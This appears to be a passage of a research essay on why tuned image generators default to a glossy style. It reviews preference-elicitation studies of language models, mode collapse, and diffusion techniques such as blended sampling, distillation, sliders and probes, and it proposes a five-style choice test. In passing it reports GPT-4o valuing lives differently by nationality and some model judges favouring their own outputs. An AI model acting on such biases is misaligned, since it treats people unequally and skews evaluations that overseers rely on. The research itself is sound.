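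People can easily attribute narrow output to the wrong training method, as a well-known mistake about a text model shows. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Conjecture, November 2022) described how OpenAI's language model text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave much the same answers where many would have been reasonable. The post's original title ended with "due to RLHF", short for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Its author later learned from several sources that OpenAI had probably not trained the model that way, and changed the title. The author wrote in the correction that they could not remember exactly how the claim had become "an unquestioned assumption".

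The author's separate notice, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, explains that OpenAI had used a method other than reinforcement learning with the same human feedback data. This invalidated the claim about reinforcement learning, but not the observations of the model's behaviour or the possible link to human judgments. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reports that OpenAI had fine-tuned text-davinci-002 on highly rated samples, and that this model showed more collapse than OpenAI's RLHF models. A commenter who had worked with samples from text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, had the opposite impression, so it remained unclear which method narrowed the output more.

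The same distinction matters for image generators, since supervised training and reinforcement learning should narrow the output by different amounts, and users can't tell from the pictures alone which one the developer used. People could at least compare text-davinci-002 with the base model davinci, which OpenAI also made available, but Simonen and colleagues had no untuned Midjourney to compare with version 6.1.

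## Tests of choice and evidence from inside the model

Researchers can see only the pictures from a finished service such as Midjourney, and these reveal little about whether a default style works like a ranking. If a model answers questions, researchers can also ask it to choose. They developed such tests on language models and could run similar ones with pictures on multimodal models, which handle both text and images.

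### Fitting a ranking to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of short descriptions from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, usually ten times in each order, and measured the strength of the preference by the share of answers each option received.

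They then fitted a utility to each outcome, in the form of a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model's probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

This procedure assigns utilities to any set of answers, even random ones, so the test is whether the utilities predict choices left out of the fit. These predictions were more accurate for larger models. Larger models also produced fewer cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. In the largest models, cycles made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triads. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option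 more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems of their own. They also found that larger models' utilities resemble one another more closely, and suspect this is because their pretraining data overlaps. A model could therefore have acquired a consistent ranking from what people write.

### When the question changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much expressed preferences depend on the format of the question in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They gave five language models survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the full text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between human answers from different countries.

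They also reran a test from *Utility Engineering* in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had valued lives differently depending on nationality. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 language models, when offered neutral answers, gave them to between 48.2 and 100 per cent of questions about stated preferences.

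A neutral answer doesn't prove indifference either. Developers train chatbots to avoid ranking nationalities, so "No preference" may be a learned response to a sensitive subject. A choice between two pictures of a teapot is less likely to prompt that response.

Mazeika and colleagues had also translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors and changed the option labels, and GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated. This is compatible with Khan and colleagues' results, because a ranking that runs from receiving a parrot to saving a child can stay much the same overall while a model often reverses its choice between two similar outcomes. A model is likely to rank five well-made pictures of the same teapot close together, so Khan and colleagues' results are the more relevant warning for a test of style.

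Order effects are harder to interpret. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. Their evidence is that averaging over both orders of the options made the utilities better at predicting new choices. But averaging would also help if the models just had a habit of choosing one letter. Letting the models give a neutral answer for the same pairs would test this explanation better.

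### One ranking or several

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (September 2026) suggest that inconsistent choices may come from several consistent rankings. They tested seven open-weight language models, which compared 50 items in each of four tasks. In the task closest to a question of taste, the models chose the funnier of two jokes. The other tasks concerned moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

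They tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses x over y and y over z at least half the time each, it should choose x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Violations exceeded what chance would explain for nearly every model and task, and significant violations remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

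Chawla and colleagues claim too much when they say that this rules out any single ranking with independent random noise, because the model in *Utility Engineering* lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Suppose glossy pictures, matte pictures and sketches have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and only the sketches have much noise, with a standard deviation of 3. Glossy pictures then beat matte ones almost every time but beat sketches only about 75 per cent of the time. These choices violate the condition even though they come from a single ranking.

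Unequal noise can't produce a cycle of majorities, however, because the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the comparisons. The cycles are therefore stronger evidence against a single ranking. In one cycle, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

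The researchers then fitted a mixture in which each answer comes from one of several Bradley–Terry rankings. For jokes, five of the seven models needed more than one ranking, with effective numbers between about 1.6 and 3.5, though the fits at both ends of that range converged poorly. But OLMo 3 7B needed the equivalent of nearly five rankings for the populations of American cities, which have only one correct order. Needing several rankings can therefore reflect patchy knowledge rather than several tastes.

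The setting matters too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which a model is deployed changes how it ranks countries.

### Choices that don't carry over

A stable ranking may also have little effect outside the choice test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven language models, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won, and the model had ranked that outcome either high or low.

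A panel of three other language models compared the results without being told which outcome was at stake. It chose the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 48.7 to 53.6). The panel could detect differences in quality, since it chose work written after an explicit appeal for effort over work written without one in 76.8 per cent of comparisons.

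This doesn't contradict the museum fire result, because the model there was answering a question about what it would choose, while Zhou and Ackerman measured the quality of work on an unrelated task. An image generator might likewise choose glossy pictures consistently without that ranking affecting how it draws, so a choice test has to measure drawing as well.

### Models as judges of pictures

*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (2025) points out that researchers have studied multimodal models as judges of pictures less than language models as judges of text. *AesBiasBench* (2025) tested 19 multimodal models on judging images for people with different tastes and identities. Smaller models tended to rely more on stereotypes about identity groups, and larger ones came closer to human preferences. A choice test should therefore leave out any description of the viewer. It should also include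 the model before tuning on ratings, since a large model may already agree with people's taste.

*How LLMs See Creativity* (2026) found that every model tested rated AI-generated images as more creative, and hand-drawn sketches as less creative, than people did. This may reflect a preference for machine-made pictures, but the AI images were polished and the sketches were sparse, so the models may have been responding to the finish. The study suggests that the models penalized visual simplicity, even though they were instructed to judge the originality of the idea. Separating the two explanations would require sparse sketches made by a generator and polished pictures made by people.

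Models don't always favour their own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 8 of 20 language models favoured their own text, 9 marked it down, and 3 showed no clear bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports that multimodal models tend to favour their own image captions, but captions are text rather than images.

No published study appears to have compared the style a model draws by default with the style it chooses as a judge, though one could exist, since work on such models is recent and scattered. The two styles might well differ, because language models' writing and judging differed after post-training.

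### A test with five styles

The test needs a model that generates and judges images with the same network. If a chatbot sends its prompts to a separate image generator, the test compares one model's judgments with another model's images.

To find the default style, an experimenter could have the model draw 20 ordinary subjects, such as a teapot or a street, 50 times each, using prompts that don't name a style. People who didn't know the purpose of the test would then sort the images into glossy renderings, natural photographs, flat illustrations, watercolours, pencil sketches or other.

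In the judging part, the five styles make ten pairs. Showing each pair in both orders, with four wordings of the question and ten answers to each, takes 800 answers per subject, or 16,000 in total. Each question should start a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

The pictures the model judges should come from other generators and from human artists. A model that mostly draws glossy pictures may draw them better than other kinds, and could then choose them for their quality rather than their style. People should check beforehand that the five pictures of each subject are about equally well made.

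Two extra conditions would help interpret a model's choices. One repeats the questions with a neutral answer available. The other asks which picture most people would prefer. If the model picks the same pictures as when asked for its own preference, its choices may only be predictions of popular taste.

**Order effects.** For each pair that includes a glossy picture, the experimenter records how often the model chooses it when it comes first and when it comes second:

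preference = (share when first + share when second) / 2

order effect = share when first − share when second

If a model chooses a picture 90 per cent of the time when it is shown first and 70 per cent when it is shown second, its preference for that picture is the average, 80 per cent, and the order effect is the difference, 20 points. If the shares are 100 and 0 per cent, the model always chose the first picture. The average is then 50 per cent, the same as if the model had answered at random. The condition that allows a neutral answer would help to show whether the model was indifferent.

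**Circular choices.** Five styles make ten groups of three. If w is the number of other styles that a style beats in most comparisons, then

number of cycles = 10 − sum of w · (w − 1) / 2 over the five styles

In a perfect ranking, the five styles have 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, and there are no cycles. If every style wins twice, there are five cycles, the maximum. A model that chose at random in each pair would average 2.5 cycles but would still have none about 12 per cent of the time, so a single subject without cycles is weak evidence. Having no cycles for nearly all 20 subjects would be much stronger evidence.

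The experimenter should average the results from the two orders before counting cycles. If the styles always appeared in alphabetical order and the model always chose the first picture, its choices would form a ranking with no cycles, based entirely on the alphabet. The experimenter should also count cycles separately for each wording, because combining wordings that produce different rankings can create a cycle that appears in none of those rankings.

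A model that prefers gloss should give up some prompt accuracy for it, within limits. In the judging part, the experimenter could show the model a prompt with ten easily checked details, along with a glossy picture that misses some of them and a matte one that misses none. If the model chooses the glossy picture 80 per cent of the time when no details are missing and 50 per cent when two are missing, it treats gloss as worth about two details.

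In the drawing part, some details should conflict with gloss, such as a chipped clay surface or flat grey light, and others should be neutral, such as the number of cups. Suppose the reference model gets 90 per cent of the neutral details and 80 per cent of the conflicting ones right, and the tuned model gets 88 and 50 per cent. Tuning would have lowered accuracy by 2 points on neutral details and 30 on conflicting ones, so about 28 points of the second drop would be due to the style rather than to a general loss of accuracy.

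| Result | Description it favours |
|---|---|
| The model mostly draws glossy pictures, chooses them across orders, wordings and subjects, and gives up some accuracy for them in both tasks | Model preference |
| After tuning, both the drawings and the choices have moved towards a ranking that raters gave independently | Inherited rater preference |
| The model draws nearly the same glossy picture from different starting noise, but its choices are evenly split or favour another style | Mode collapse |
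| The reference model already draws and chooses gloss as often as the tuned one | A style common in the pretraining data |

The results in the top two rows could occur together, since a preference can be inherited. The mode-collapse result would be evidence against a single ranking that guides both drawing and judging, but the model could still have a disposition that applies only to drawing. It might also have learned from people's complaints about the "AI look" to rate glossy images lower when judging.

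If a model's drawings matched its judgments, that might be only because it learned both from similar pictures, so an intervention would be more informative. Mazeika and colleagues changed a language model's utilities by fine-tuning it on about 10,000 choices so that its answers matched those of a simulated citizens' assembly. An experimenter could likewise train a multimodal model to choose matte pictures, without training it to draw any, and see whether its drawings became more matte. If they did for subjects and media outside the training set, the same ranking would probably be influencing both its choices and its drawings.

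### Recovering variety without retraining

Researchers with access to a generator's weights can also change how it makes a picture and see whether lost variety returns. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) used DRaFT, a direct backpropagation method, to tune Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Stable Diffusion XL on PickScore and HPSv2. When prompted for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn, a tuned model repeated much the same pose and background, whereas the reference model varied both.

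Their remedy runs both models and blends their predictions at every denoising step:

blended prediction = γ · reference prediction + (1 − γ) · tuned prediction

The weight γ starts at 1, when the picture is pure noise, and falls to 0 by the end, so the reference model controls the early steps and the tuned model controls the late ones. In a study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes comparing sets of nine pictures, and they favoured the blended sampling over the tuned model alone for both variety and quality.

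Jena and colleagues also devised a measure called spectral distance, which distinguishes a loss of variety from a change of look. It compares how widely two sets of pictures spread along their main directions of variation, and is unaffected by any shift of the whole set. If tuning made every picture glossier by the same amount in the measured features, FID would rise but spectral distance would stay at zero. Blending gave a better balance of reward and variety than a KL penalty did for models tuned on PickScore, with a smaller advantage for models tuned on HPSv2.

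The reference model supplied the variety in this experiment, so the results don't show that tuning had only suppressed it. If one illustrator sketches nine different scenes and another paints them, the finished pictures show that the painter can handle varied scenes, but not that the painter would have composed them. The tuned model had at least kept its ability to finish compositions that it rarely produced on its own.

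Jena and colleagues observed that the tuned models' pictures became more "cartoony", even when the prompt asked for a photo. They also observed that blending preserved much of this effect, although it restored the compositions. This fits the earlier suggestion that the early steps determine the composition and the later ones add the rewarded look. Reversing the blend would test this suggestion. If the tuned model ran the early steps and the reference model ran the late ones, the pictures should have repetitive compositions but look less cartoony.

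### Skipping the first step

Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, provide better evidence of suppression, although in a different kind of model. They studied distilled generators, which developers train to imitate a slower model while using far fewer steps to make each image. These generators also lose variety. A new taste is an unlikely cause of this mode collapse, because the training they study imitates another model instead of following raters' scores.

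The slow model, Stable Diffusion XL, took 50 steps and had a mean DreamSim distance of 0.337 over five prompts, where a higher distance means more varied images. A distilled version took four steps and scored 0.264. When Gandikota and Bau used the slow model for the first step and the distilled one for the rest, the average rose to 0.350, slightly above the slow model's, though the hybrid did not exceed the slow model for pictures of beaches or people. Variety was highest when the slow model's step used almost no guidance, which may explain part of the gain.

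They then skipped the distilled model's first step without using the slow model. FID, measured here against real photographs, fell from 15.52 to 10.12, a closer match than the slow model's 12.74. The distilled model must therefore have been able to produce a wider range of pictures on its own than it normally did. However, FID reflects both variety and realism, and the pictures were of somewhat lower quality than the hybrid's.

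The same experiment would be simple to run on a generator tuned to human scores, though it would probably have to skip several steps, because such generators spread the work over many more steps. If variety returned, that would mean tuning had suppressed it. Otherwise, the generator might have lost the ability to produce varied images, or the later steps might be narrowing the output as well.

Gandikota and Bau also developed a way to see when a generator settles on a composition. At any step, they remove all the noise that the network currently predicts and look at the picture that remains. For a flow model, the equivalent estimate is

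estimated picture = x_t − t · predicted direction

Distilled models settled most of the composition in their first step, while the slow model took about 30 per cent of its steps to do the same. With one prompt for a dog and a cat on a sofa, an estimate partway through contained a cat's face, but the finished picture showed only the dog.

This technique could help explain why a tuned generator produces glossy images when the user asks for something plain. If the estimates look matte at first and turn shiny later, the network registered the request and later steps overrode it. If they look shiny as soon as any surface is visible, the network may never have registered the request.

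### Style directions and represented values

Researchers can also adjust a generator's style from the inside. Concept Sliders are small sets of added weights that strengthen or weaken one attribute, such as a person's age or smile, while leaving the original network in place. Similar add-ons teach a generator a style from examples. Gandikota and Bau trained add-ons for watercolour and crayon on Stable Diffusion XL and applied them to distilled versions of the model without further training.

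Gandikota and Bau measured the effect by how much each add-on changed the picture's CLIP score. For watercolour, the change was 34.3 per cent on the original model and between 27.5 and 39.2 per cent on four distilled ones. They conclude that distillation preserves a model's internal representation of concepts even when its output becomes less varied. The evidence is somewhat indirect for styles, because an add-on trained on watercolours carries its own information about watercolour. But it could hardly have worked so well if the networks had stopped organizing visual information in compatible ways.

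Tuning on human scores can itself work like a slider. Jena and colleagues stored the effect of tuning as additional weights, which they could multiply by any number between 0 and 1. Lower values moved the generator back towards its reference model, reducing the rewarded look and restoring variety.

Finding a direction inside a generator that changes a style does not show that the generator represents that style as better. Turning up an age slider makes faces older, but this isn't evidence that the generator values old age. Researchers also choose which sliders to build, so the existence of a gloss slider would mainly reflect someone's interest in gloss.

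Mazeika and colleagues looked for something closer to a value. They trained linear probes, which are weighted sums of a language model's internal activity, to predict the utilities of outcomes. In larger models, the probes were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent utility internally.

The LAION aesthetic predictor, which is also a linear probe, is a reason for caution. It predicts people's ratings from CLIP's embeddings, although CLIP was not trained on preferences. A probe can therefore predict people's taste from information in a network even if the network does not use that information to rank anything.

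To find a value in an image generator, a researcher could train a probe on the network's activity partway through denoising to predict how much people will like the picture. The probe should also work for media that were not in its training set. The researcher could then increase activity along the probe's direction. If every picture simply became shinier, the direction would control gloss, but if the changes differed from one medium to another and people liked them all, it would be tracking appeal.

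Suppressing the same activity would test whether the default style depends on it. If it does, the glossy look should fade from pictures made with ordinary prompts, but the generator should still be able to make a glossy picture when asked. A researcher would also need to repeat the experiment on the reference model. If the direction existed there but had little effect on the pictures, tuning probably connected existing information about people's taste to image generation. That result would be evidence of both inheritance and an internal ranking.
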